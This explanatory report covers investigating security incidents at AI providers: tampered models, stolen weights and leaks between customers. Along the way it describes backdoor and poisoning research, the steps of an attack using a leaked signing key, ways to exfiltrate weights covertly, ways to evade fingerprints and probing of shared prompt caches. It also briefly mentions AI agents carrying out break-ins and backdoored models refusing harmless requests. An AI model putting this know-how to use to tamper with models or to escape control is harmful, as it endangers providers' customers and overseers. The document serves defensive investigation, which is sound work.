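Checking a version number against the maker's own list of releases is easier, and in one case it would have exposed the tampered package. In May 2026, attackers uploaded version 2.4.6 of Mistral AI's programming library to PyPI. Mistral AI had never released that version, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack. The malware ran only when a program loaded the library, so it did not affect LiteLLM, which calls Mistral AI's servers without using the library.

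### Tracing an altered model

The same methods partly work for model weights. The model's maker calculates a digest for each weight file, lists the digests in a manifest and signs it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The provider can check the files when they arrive and again each time a server loads them.

Customers of a hosted model never receive its files, so they depend on the provider's records. To find which customers used an altered version, the provider needs to know which digest each server had loaded and when, and which server answered each request. Without a record of which server answered each request, it can only list every customer that used the model while any server was running the altered version.

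A model can change while its name stays the same. Providers commonly offer a short name that points to the current version and a longer one, often with a date, that stays with a single version. A customer that uses the short name gets new versions automatically, so it needs to save the exact version returned with each answer if it wants to know later which one it used. The longer name is still only the provider's label, so an intruder could replace the weights behind it without changing the name.

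Providers usually introduce a new version in stages, sending it a small part of the traffic first. Suppose a provider with 10,000 enterprise customers sends 5% of its traffic to a new version for a day, and the version turns out to be altered. If the provider selected 5% of its customers, the altered version handled every request from those 500 customers that day. If it selected requests at random, a customer that sent 100 requests had a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of receiving at least one answer from the altered version. Nearly every active customer is then in scope, with about one in 20 of its answers that day affected.

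Anthropic had this problem in August and September 2025, when accidental faults in its infrastructure lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that one fault sent requests to servers configured for a different purpose. It affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Once a person's first request had gone to the wrong servers, later ones were likely to go there too, so a few people got far more bad answers than the average suggests.

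### When the signing key leaks

AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026), a security bulletin of 14 May, describes a signing flaw in the Python library for Amazon SageMaker, a service on which companies train and run their own models. The library signed model files so that a server could check them before loading, but it used HMAC, a method in which the same secret key both creates and checks signatures. Every server that checks files therefore needs the key, and anyone who reads it there can forge signatures.

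The library stored the key as an environment variable of the server, and SageMaker returned it in plain text to anyone with permission to ask for a description of the model. An attacker needed two permissions, one to request the description and one to write to the storage that held the model files:

1. The attacker requests the description and copies the key from it.
2. The attacker replaces the model file with one that contains hostile code.
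3. The attacker signs the new file with the copied key.
4. The server checks the signature, finds it valid and runs the code.

A second flaw made even this unnecessary for models run by a program called Triton. The library loaded those files, whose format can carry executable code, without checking them.

AWS described the flaws but did not report an attack. The hostile code would run on the server that handles requests, so an attacker could read customers' prompts as well as change the answers.

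AWS fixed the library in versions 2.257.2 and 3.8.0. Updating it protects new models, but a model built with an older version may keep the exposed key until its owner rebuilds it. Before the rebuild, a valid signature is very weak evidence that nobody tampered with the model, so the owner should check who requested descriptions of the model and who wrote to its storage, and compare the stored files with an independent copy.

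### Alterations made before signing, and the models that inherit them

A signature can't reveal a change made before the maker signed the weights. An intruder can tamper with a model by adding documents to its training data, without touching the finished files. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. This held for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). The maker of such a model would calculate correct digests and sign it, unaware of the tampering.

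Customers' fine-tuned versions may inherit the change. Which of them do depends on how the provider stores them, and when the customer made them.

| Customer's version | Effect of an altered base model |
|---|---|
| Adapter that runs on the shared base model | Every answer while the altered base is in service, even if the customer trained the adapter earlier |
| Private full copy made before the alteration | None |
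| Private full copy made from the altered base | Continues after the provider restores the base |
| Adapter trained on the altered base, now running on the restored one | Uncertain, needs testing |

The third row is easy to forget. If a provider restores the original base model and closes the incident, the altered weights keep running in every private copy made from the tampered version.

Further training doesn't reliably remove hidden behaviour. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper, Zhang, Rando and colleagues altered 0.1% of the training data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then trained the models further to be helpful and harmless assistants. Three of the four kinds of attack they tried still had a measurable effect afterwards. The result shows that tampering can survive further training, but not how likely that is for a particular customer,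 because customers often use much larger models and their fine-tuning data differs from the researchers'.

Further training can even bring out hidden behaviour. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models that behaved normally until someone fine-tuned them on ordinary data. The models then did things such as inserting advertising or refusing harmless requests. A provider that tested only the base model would have missed this behaviour.

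An altered model can also pass on its traits to models trained on its output. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model could pick up a trait from another model with the same base, even when the training output consisted only of number sequences. An investigator's list of descendants should therefore include models trained on the altered model's output.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that people who hold a model's weights can use to search for backdoor triggers. It exploits a poisoned model's tendency to memorise its poisoned training examples, and it recovered working triggers from many models without advance information about what to look for. A provider could run such a scan on each private copy made from an altered base model, starting with the copies that handle the most sensitive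 work.

### Tests for a changed model

A customer of a hosted model can only compare its answers, which is harder than comparing files because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The customer therefore has to compare two sets of answers statistically.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin set out a method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The customer sends a set of prompts to the provider several times each, and does the same with a reference copy of the model. The test scores how similar each pair of answers is, for example by counting the positions where both have the same token. It then calculates

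D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are reference answers to a prompt, y and y′ are the provider's answers to it, k is the similarity score and E stands for the average. If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and D is close to zero. Suppose the average score is 0.60 within the reference set, 0.62 within the provider's set and 0.55 across the two. D is then 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.12. To judge whether that is large, the customer repeats the calculation many times with two sets from the reference model, and raises an alarm if the provider's figure exceeds 95% of the results.

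Gao and colleagues' test detected a typical change to a model 77.4% of the time, using about ten answers per prompt. The changes included fine-tuning and quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save money. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. The test can't identify the cause of a difference, and cost-cutting is a more ordinary explanation than sabotage. A customer that ran the test daily would get about 18 false alarms a year, because 5% of tests on an unchanged model raise one by chance.

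Testing can miss a hidden trigger. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, a customer testing with 1,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed that tests based only on text are also unreliable when a provider sends just some of the traffic to a different model, which an intruder could do too.

Some providers return the text along with the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these probabilities can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, using requests for one token of output. An alteration hidden behind a trigger will often slightly shift the probabilities for ordinary prompts too, so this method has a better chance of detecting it.

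| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | A reference copy, or answers saved earlier | Triggers absent from the prompts; a change to part of the traffic |
| Tracking probabilities | A provider that returns them; earlier measurements | Changes made before the first measurement |
| Scanning for triggers | The weights | Hidden behaviour unlike the kinds it looks for |
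| Checking digests | The files on the provider's servers | Changes made before the maker calculated the digests |

If a model's weights are public, the customer can run its own reference copy and compare its answers with the provider's. With a closed model, the customer has to save answers in advance and can detect only changes since then. If a comparison flags a difference, the customer has a reason to ask the provider for that day's deployment records, which can show whether the weights changed and on which servers.

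### Whether it has happened

As of early December 2026, no attacker is publicly known to have altered the weights of a model that a commercial provider was serving to customers. Hugging Face looked for alterations after its break-in and found none. Fireworks AI disclosed that intruders may have reached incomplete models but did not report any changes to them. This is fairly weak reassurance, because the tests available to customers miss the kind of change a careful attacker would make, and few providers publish digests of what their servers are running.

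In the closest public case, xAI announced in May 2025 that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok, its chatbot on X. Grok began raising a political claim about South Africa in unrelated conversations, and users noticed within hours because the behaviour was obvious. A check of Grok's weights would have found nothing wrong, so investigators need the history of a model's prompt as well as its files.

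## Stolen model weights

Copying a model's weights doesn't change how the model works, so tests for changes to the model won't detect the theft. Customers' keys and data may also be untouched. The theft still affects every customer that uses the model, because the thief can now study it without usage limits or monitoring.

Suppose a customer runs an assistant that reads incoming email, and a thief wants to write a message that makes it forward confidential files. The thief might need thousands of attempts through the customer's product, and someone could notice them. With the model's weights, the thief can test messages on a private machine and use the model's internal calculations to improve each one. The customer's logs may contain only the message that worked.

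A thief can also remove the safeguards built into the model, as *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* by CBS News explains for models with public weights. Anthropic also uses separate classifiers, which run outside the model, to check some inputs and outputs for help with weapons. A thief who has only the main model can't practice evading such filters, so investigators should check whether the intruder could also read the filters' weights.

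The provider can't cancel a stolen copy of a model the way it can cancel a stolen key. It can retire the model and move customers to a new one, but later models built from the stolen one may share its weaknesses. The scope therefore has no clear end. It includes companies that sign up after the theft and those that use the same model through another cloud platform, whether or not the law requires the provider to report the theft.

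Legal action may limit how widely others can use stolen weights. NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request can have some effect.

### Use of a model without its weights

Unauthorised use through a provider is much easier to end than use of stolen weights. In 2025 an xAI employee left a key on GitHub that gave access to at least 60 private and fine-tuned models, some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that the key still worked on 30 April, nearly two months after the security company GitGuardian alerted the employee. Anyone who found the key could have queried the models, but revoking it would have ended their access.

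The same distinction applies to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how a contractor's employee and some colleagues got into the model in spring 2026. They guessed its online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which they knew from data stolen from Mercor, a recruitment company that had been a victim of the March tampering with LiteLLM. The article reports that the group used the model, but not that anyone copied its weights. An investigator needs to establish which permission the intruder had, because an account that can send requests to a model usually can't read its files.

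### Base weights and a customer's own weights

A customer's fine-tuned weights, even a small adapter for a public model, may reveal the data the customer trained them on. This risk applies to Fireworks AI customers whose models the October intruders may have reached.

Some training data can leak through a model's answers alone. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce exact passages from its training text. Someone with the weights can go further by asking the model unlimited questions, reading the probability of every word, and retraining it.

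Thieves can also compare the customer's model with its public base. If the fine-tuned model assigns a record a much higher probability than the base does, the record was probably in the training data. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites such a test on LoRA models that reached an AUC of about 0.77. Given one record from the training data and one from elsewhere, the test ranks the training record higher about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The thief must already have a candidate record to test, so the method can confirm that a known patient was in a hospital's dataset but doesn't by itself produce the patient's file.

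Recovering unknown text is harder. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) uses the differences between the two models to reconstruct training examples, and its method outperformed earlier ones. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), researchers repeated some phone numbers more often than others in the training data of two small models. They then gave each model the email text that came before a number and checked whether it completed the number exactly. Models generally memorise repeated text more reliably, so a number that appears in every email signature is at greater risk than one that appears once.

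Stolen weights may still expose private facts that a model seems to have forgotten after more training on other data. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) found that an attacker could make some of these facts recoverable again by fine-tuning the model on its own answers to made-up questions, without knowing any of the true answers. The attacker needs a copy of the model they can train, which a thief has.

Other methods reveal only what kind of data a model was trained on. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) searches a large text collection for documents similar to the training data. In some cases, a model trained on those documents performed nearly as well as the original. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mix of datasets used in fine-tuning. Either method could be useful to a competitor, but neither exposes an individual's record.

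A customer whose fine-tuned weights were stolen should therefore treat everyone in the training data as exposed. Logs can't show whose records the thief recovered, because the extraction happens on the thief's machines. The customer can still set priorities by searching its own copy of the dataset for passwords, identity numbers and records that appear many times.

### Finding the copies and who could read them

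A provider usually has many copies of a model, and the investigator has to list them all.

| Copy | Who can usually read it | What would suggest theft |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights in storage | Release staff and deployment programs | A full read with no matching deployment |
| Files and memory on serving machines | Administrators of those machines | Weight files moved to an unusual folder or machine |
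| Checkpoints from training | Researchers | Large reads long after training ended |
| Smaller versions made for cheaper serving | Engineers who test them | Reads outside a test |
| Backups | Storage administrators | A restoration nobody requested |
| Copies held by cloud partners and early testers | Their own staff | Only their records can show this |

Servers read the whole model whenever they start, so storage logs contain many legitimate full reads. The investigator can match each one to a server start in the deployment history and examine any that don't match. A careful thief may copy one file at a time over several weeks, so adding up all the reads by each identity is safer than looking only for large ones.

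A read of the weights shows that someone accessed them. To establish that they were copied, the investigator usually has to check how much data left the system.

### The transfer calculation

A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up 1 terabyte, so exfiltrating it at 100 gigabytes a day would take 10 days. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights are public, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Exfiltrating a closed model of that size would take 28 days at the same precision and transfer rate.

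Compressing the weights shortens the transfer. Companies already store weights at 8 or 4 bits, but they need the compressed model to work immediately, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) replaced small groups of weights with the nearest entries from a shared list, recorded the remaining error in the same way, and then trained the rebuilt model further.

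| Bits per parameter | Size of a trillion-parameter model | Time at 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 20 days |
| 8 | 1 TB | 10 days |
| 4 | 500 GB | 5 days |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 1.4 days |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 3 hours |

The evidence for the smallest sizes is limited. At 1.15 bits per weight, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% before compression. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but they count from 16-bit weights. A thief who starts with an 8-bit file would shrink it about sevenfold.

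A 7-billion-parameter model did much worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per parameter. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, so its size may not be the cause. Measurements of a 70-billion-parameter model suggested that 0.1 bits per parameter might be possible, but Brown and colleagues did not test how well that model worked afterwards. An investigator can reasonably take 1 to 2 bits per parameter as the size of the smallest useful copy, while noting that better methods may lower the figure.

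#### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief may avoid an obvious transfer by hiding the weights in the provider's normal answers to accounts the thief controls. Brown and colleagues calculate the time in days as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the model's size, c the fraction left after compression, E the data each account receives per day, N the number of accounts and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. In their example, the model takes up 3.6 terabytes, and the thief has 200,000 accounts and hides data in a tenth of what they receive.

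| What each account receives per day | Hidden data per day | Uncompressed model | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

If the provider has a 0.1% chance of detecting the thief each day, the chance of success is 0.999^T, where T is the number of days the theft takes. For text alone, that is 0.25% without compression and 83% with it. These figures favour the thief in two ways. Compressing 32-fold leaves half a bit per parameter, and the smaller test model had already lost eight points on MMLU at 0.58 bits. The formula also keeps the daily chance of detection constant, although 200,000 coordinated accounts would probably attract more attention than a few. Even so, the formula shows that a provider of images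 or audio can't rely on the size of its weights for protection.

### Limits on outbound traffic

A provider can cap how much data leaves the systems that hold its weights. In May 2025, Anthropic described the more than 100 security measures it had adopted with Claude Opus 4, including preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth and a rule that a second person must authorise access to weights. Its systems can block unusual traffic that suggests theft. The company said that setting the bandwidth limits had forced it to learn how data normally leaves its systems, which an investigator needs to know to recognise abnormal traffic.

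A cap on outbound data also helps investigators work out how much an intruder could have taken, even if the detailed traffic logs are gone. Suppose a provider enforces a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, and an intruder had access for three days. The intruder could have taken at most 300 gigabytes, so the full 1-terabyte file can't have been stolen. But 300 gigabytes is enough for a trillion-parameter model at 2.4 bits per parameter, so the provider can't rule out a compressed copy.

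The calculation holds only if the intruder couldn't change the limit and the limit covered every way out. A transfer between two storage accounts at the same cloud company may never cross the provider's network boundary, and an employee with a portable drive avoids the network. Brown and colleagues recommend keeping the servers that run a language model separate from those that produce images and audio, because text needs so little bandwidth that the limit on the language model's servers can be very low.

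Caps on outbound traffic do little to protect a customer's adapter. At 100 gigabytes a day, a 500-megabyte adapter would take about seven minutes to copy out, and nobody would notice the extra traffic. The investigator has to rely on records of storage reads instead.

The 2024 report on securing weights by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, predates these published measures. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 ways to attack weights and five levels of security against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to nation-states. SecurityWeek reported at the time that the report mainly recommended limiting who and what can access the weights, along with measures to stop them being copied out.

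Since then, at least one large developer has begun using the recommended bandwidth limits, but research on compression has made any given limit less protective. Anthropic's 2025 policy required strong protection against non-state attackers, a lower standard than protection against governments. AI agents can also carry out break-ins, as happened in the July intrusion at Hugging Face. In a later report, RAND extended its framework to the methods developers use to build models. Those methods can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, and such leaks would not appear in traffic records.

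### Recognising a stolen copy in use

If a thief offers the model to others, the owner may be able to recognise it by a fingerprint, a distinctive pattern the model already has, or by a watermark, a mark the owner added.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model is derived from the original by asking it multiple-choice questions that the original reliably answers wrongly and that unrelated models answer differently. In one example with 40 questions, a derived model gave the same answer as the original to 39, and an unrelated model to 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method recognised 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. In a separate test of models running under different prompts and settings, it recognised 93.5% with the same false alarm rate.

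Even a 1% false alarm rate is a problem in a wide search. If an owner tests 1,000 services and one of them runs a stolen copy, the test will flag about ten innocent services, and the chance that a flagged service is the guilty one is only about 8%. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for an older test that compares models' outputs. That test recognised 146 of 160 derived models and raised one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons. In the same search, this would raise the chance to about 69%, although the false alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm.

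A customer that fine-tuned a public model has a harder task, because it has to show that the suspect model came from its own version when thousands of others may descend from the same base. Li and colleagues' method can help if the customer can obtain the weights of the suspect and of a third model from the same family. Separate rounds of fine-tuning usually move the weights in unrelated directions, so a parent's descendants lie in different directions from it, while the paths from one descendant to its parent and to a sibling overlap. The method identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-child pairs, but it was only 82.4% accurate, averaged over the two groups, at telling such pairs from siblings. The method can therefore provide useful supporting evidence, but it is too weak to support an accusation alone.

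A watermark can also help trace the theft. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit code in one layer of a model, recording the time and location of that copy. If each server's copy carried its own code, investigators could use a recovered copy to identify which server to examine and when the theft could have begun. Fewer than 3% of the hidden bits changed during further training, and error correction recovered the full code. However, investigators need the suspect's weights to read the code, and Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal. Compressing the weights to about 1 bit each would probably alter them far more than the training did.

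Deliberate evasion also defeats many fingerprints. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten recent schemes as a dishonest host would, and largely or completely defeated them while keeping the model useful to ordinary users. Some attacks blocked the most likely first words of an answer, and others filtered out strange-looking questions. Keeping the prompts secret helps, at least for some schemes. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that attackers who knew only the general method rarely escaped detection, but those who had the secret prompts could escape it completely. If an owner reveals the prompts in court, they will probably stop working.

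Sometimes a model's label is enough to reveal its origin. In March 2026 a developer noticed the label "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in a response from Cursor's Composer 2 model, which showed that Cursor had built it on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that the use was authorised, through Fireworks AI. A careless thief could reveal a stolen model in the same way, but if the thief runs the model privately, the owner has nothing to test.

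### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation needs no intrusion because the person doing it sends requests as a customer, possibly through many accounts, and pays for them unless the keys are stolen. It may break the provider's terms, but it doesn't expose other customers' data or the original weights. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform much worse than the originals, though they also cite research that recovered a model's exact final layer through queries.

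Distillation also leaves its evidence in request logs, as large volumes of systematic questions, rather than in the storage reads and outbound traffic that reveal weight theft. A security flaw can make the distinction less clear. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Xint found in OpenAI's compaction, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces, the working a model produces before it answers, from one model to another. That could make distillation cheaper, still without access to the weights.

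A provider can test for some kinds of copying. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a test for whether a model was trained on another model's judgements of its work. The provider builds a secret pattern into the judgements, measures how strongly the suspect model's correct answers follow it, and ranks the suspect against M models trained without those judgements. If none of them scores as high, the probability of such a result by chance is 1/(M + 1), so the provider needs at least 19 comparison models to reach 5% and 99 to reach 1%.

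### Public cases

The best-known leaks came from people who had legitimate copies. Meta's first LLaMA model spread online in March 2023 after the company had given it to approved researchers. In 2024 an anonymous user posted a Mistral AI model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Nasery and colleagues recount that the model was proprietary and had been shared privately for early access. Outbound traffic from the developers' own servers would have revealed neither leak, so a list of copies has to include those given to partners.

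As of early December 2026, no leading developer is publicly known to have lost the full weights of a closed model to an intruder. A thief who wanted to use such a model in secret would have no reason to publish it, and the developer might discover the theft only by checking storage and traffic records before they expire.

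## Leaks between customers on shared servers

Unlike the theft of model weights, a leak of prompts, answers or billing details between customers doesn't require a break-in. The same servers handle many customers' requests at once, and a fault can mix them up. Some flaws also let one paying customer spy on others. In both cases, the scope of the incident depends on which customers shared a machine, a cache or a connection at a particular moment.

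### How one server handles many customers

Serving software groups requests from different customers into a batch, because a graphics processor would be partly idle if it worked on one prompt at a time. At each step, the processor computes the next token for every request in the batch. When one request is finished, a waiting one takes its place, so the mix of customers keeps changing. The processor's memory holds the intermediate calculations for all the requests in the batch, and the software must track which block of memory belongs to which request.

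The software may then cache a prompt's calculations for later prompts. A request also passes through routers, which choose a machine, and proxies, which pass traffic on, before it reaches the processor. Opening a network connection takes time, so these programs usually keep a pool of open connections and use each one for many requests in turn.

Some platforms also run customers' own programs and models. Each customer's program runs in a container, which limits what it can see of the machine. Containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system, so a program that escapes its container may be able to reach the others.

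| What customers share | How the separation can fail | Record that shows who was together |
|---|---|---|
| Batch on a graphics processor | The software mixes up memory or answers | Request identifiers in each batch, with start and end times |
| Prompt cache | One customer can detect or reuse another's prompt | The account that created each entry, and every account that reused it |
| Connections and proxies | An answer goes to a later request on the same connection | Connection identifier and order of requests, including cancelled ones |
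| Router | A request goes to the wrong group of servers | Request identifier and the server that answered |
| Machine running several containers | A program takes control of the machine | History of which customers' containers ran on which machine |

Billing records contain little of the information needed to scope a leak between customers. They might show that two customers used the same model in the same minute, but the provider may have been running that model on hundreds of machines. Suppose 10,000 customers used a model in a given hour, and one machine mixed up answers for 20 seconds while handling requests from 50 of them. If the provider recorded which machine handled each request and when, it can limit the scope to those 50 customers instead of including all 10,000.

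### Data sent to the wrong person

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI traced the problem to the library its servers used to fetch users' details from a cache.

1. A server asked for one user's details over a connection from a shared pool, then cancelled the request before reading the reply.
2. The connection went back into the pool with the reply still waiting.
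3. The next request on that connection, made for another user, received the leftover reply.

The leftover data was usually the wrong type and caused an error. When the type happened to match, the server treated another user's data as valid. OpenAI made a change at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March that caused a spike in cancelled requests, and the fault became much more common.

OpenAI found that the fault might have revealed payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers (paying users) who were active in the nine hours from 1 a.m. To see them, another subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those hours, and OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data anyone actually saw was "extremely low". The 1.2% therefore counts subscribers whose details could have been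 seen, and they were a smaller share of all subscribers.

Data may also have leaked outside the nine-hour window. OpenAI wrote that the same kind of leak could have happened before 20 March, although it had not confirmed any cases. The faulty library was already in use, and the change that morning only made the bug's trigger more frequent.

OpenAI had to combine several data sources to identify the affected subscribers, which suggests that no single log recorded who had received whose details. It then added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it, and improved its logging of mismatches. A check like this helps with scoping as well as prevention, since each mismatch it catches can identify both the data's owner and the person who nearly received it.

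In September 2025, a similar fault affected Google's Vertex AI, a service for running models from many makers. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), some internal proxies mishandled requests with a certain header. This put connections out of sync, so the answer to one request was sent in reply to a later one. The fault affected streaming requests, where the answer arrives piece by piece, to Claude, Mistral AI's models and many open-weight models. It did not affect Google's own models, dedicated endpoints or private endpoints.

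Google discovered the problem on 23 September, fixed it for Claude on 26 September and for everything else by 28 September, and published its bulletin on 21 October. The bulletin gives the time of each fix but not when the problem began, and it describes the number of misdirected answers only as "limited". Customers that used only Gemini or a dedicated endpoint could rule themselves out, but those that streamed answers from Claude couldn't tell from the bulletin whether any had been misdirected, or how far back to look.

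Customers whose data leaks this way rarely discover it themselves. The person who receives another customer's answer may notice that it makes no sense, but the customer it was meant for may see only an error or another odd reply. On 5 June 2026, several users reported that Claude's API had returned answers to other people's prompts. *AI API security* (2026), by the security company cside, treats the reports as unconfirmed because Anthropic's status page listed only "elevated errors" over about three hours. cside advises customers to log details of each request and response so that they can distinguish a model's mistake from another customer's answer.

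That distinction is hard to make because language models can invent convincing personal details. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a ChatGPT answer that appeared to contain a stranger's medical records. Reviewers first closed the report as "not reproducible". After an internal review confirmed a fault that occurred "only in narrow conditions", OpenAI reopened the report, fixed the fault and paid a $2,000 reward. Uzonyi calls the records authentic, but OpenAI did not confirm that they belonged to a real person.

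Repeating the prompt is a poor way to check a reported leak, because the leak may have depended on which other requests were on the server at that moment. The provider needs to search its own records for the reported text, or for the requests that ran alongside the suspicious one. If the customer has zero data retention, there may be no text to search, leaving only the records of which requests ran together.

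### Share of requests and share of customers

Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 sent requests to the wrong type of server but did not reveal one customer's data to another. The incident is useful for scoping because Anthropic published the share of requests it affected and the share of users it affected on Claude Code, its coding agent.

| Measure | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when the fault began on 5 August | About 0.8% |
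| Requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August | 16% |
| Claude Code users with at least one misdirected message during the period | About 30% |
| Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% |
| Requests on Google's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% |

The increase in late August followed a routine change on the 29th to the way Anthropic spread traffic across its servers.

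If the fault had affected each request independently with a probability of 0.8%, someone who sent n requests would have had a 1 − 0.992ⁿ chance of being affected, or 7.7% for ten requests, 55% for 100 and 98% for 500. People who regularly use a coding agent such as Claude Code can send hundreds of requests in a few weeks, so independent errors would probably have affected most of them. The actual share was lower, probably in part because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first.

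Suppose 10,000 people each send 500 requests, divided into ten conversations of 50, and a fault misdirects 0.8% of the total, or 40,000 requests.

| What the router assigns to a server | People affected | Misdirected requests per affected person |
|---|---|---|
| Each request separately | 9,820 | 4 |
| Each conversation as a whole | 772 | 52 |
| Each person's whole traffic | 80 | 500 |

The provider would report the same 0.8% in all three cases. Counting companies gives another figure. If the router assigns whole conversations and the 10,000 people work for 100 companies of equal size, each company has 1,000 conversations, and the chance that the fault affects at least one of them is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.97%. The fault then affects 0.8% of requests, 7.7% of people and almost certainly every company.

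An enterprise customer needs a list of its own affected requests, because it can do little with the percentage affected across all customers. Anthropic's privacy controls slowed the search for the cause of an incident by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, but a provider can produce the list from routing records without reading any conversations.

Two other faults overlapped with this one. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, and the other sometimes made a model discard the most likely next word. Neither affected Bedrock or Vertex AI, and the models and dates differed too. An investigator who grouped all complaints about poor answers together would have mixed three sets of customers, so each fault needs its own list of models, platforms and dates.

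### Shared prompt caches

A model responds faster when the opening of a prompt is already cached. If customers share a cache, someone can guess the opening of another customer's prompt, send it, and infer from a fast response that the guess was right. Providers can keep a separate cache for each user, share one within each organisation, or share one among all customers. Only the last option lets one company learn about another's prompts this way.

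Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). In each test, they compared 250 response times for prompts that matched an earlier one with 250 for new random prompts. They found caching at eight providers and a cache shared among all customers at seven, including Fireworks AI and, for one embedding model, OpenAI. After they reported the results, at least five providers made changes, and OpenAI fixed its shared cache.

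Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct unknown prompts, because a single wrong token ends the match and every guess is added to the cache, which spoils later measurements. Laboratory attacks have gone further. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reviews three that succeeded up to 100% of the time against unprotected copies of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. But Gu and colleagues point out that one of the three ran without network delays, relied on clearing the cache between attempts and took more than 200 measurements per token. These results are good evidence that shared caches are unsafe, but weak evidence that anyone has read a commercial customer's prompts this way.

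Later work found the same weakness in requests sent through an intermediary. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks AI in late 2025. It detected no sharing of cached text between accounts when customers called the providers directly. When the same requests went through OpenRouter, which sent them under its own account, all three providers reused cached text between OpenRouter users. This happened with every test request at Groq and with 4.8% at OpenAI. Sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider keys.

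The providers separated customers' caches as designed, but they treated all of OpenRouter's users as one customer. The same can happen when a company sends all its end customers' requests under one API key. Only the company's own request records could then show whose prompts had shared a cache.

The scope of a cache leak also covers a longer period than the suspicious activity. If someone probed a shared cache between 10 and 11 a.m. and entries last up to 24 hours, prompts sent since 10 a.m. the previous day are in scope. Each probe looks like an ordinary request, but a long series of nearly identical prompts with very short answers would be a reason to investigate.

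Some providers report how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache, and customers can save that number. A high count on a prompt that nobody in the company has sent before suggests that the cache is shared with other customers, unless the prompt begins with widely used text. The count doesn't show who the other customer is.

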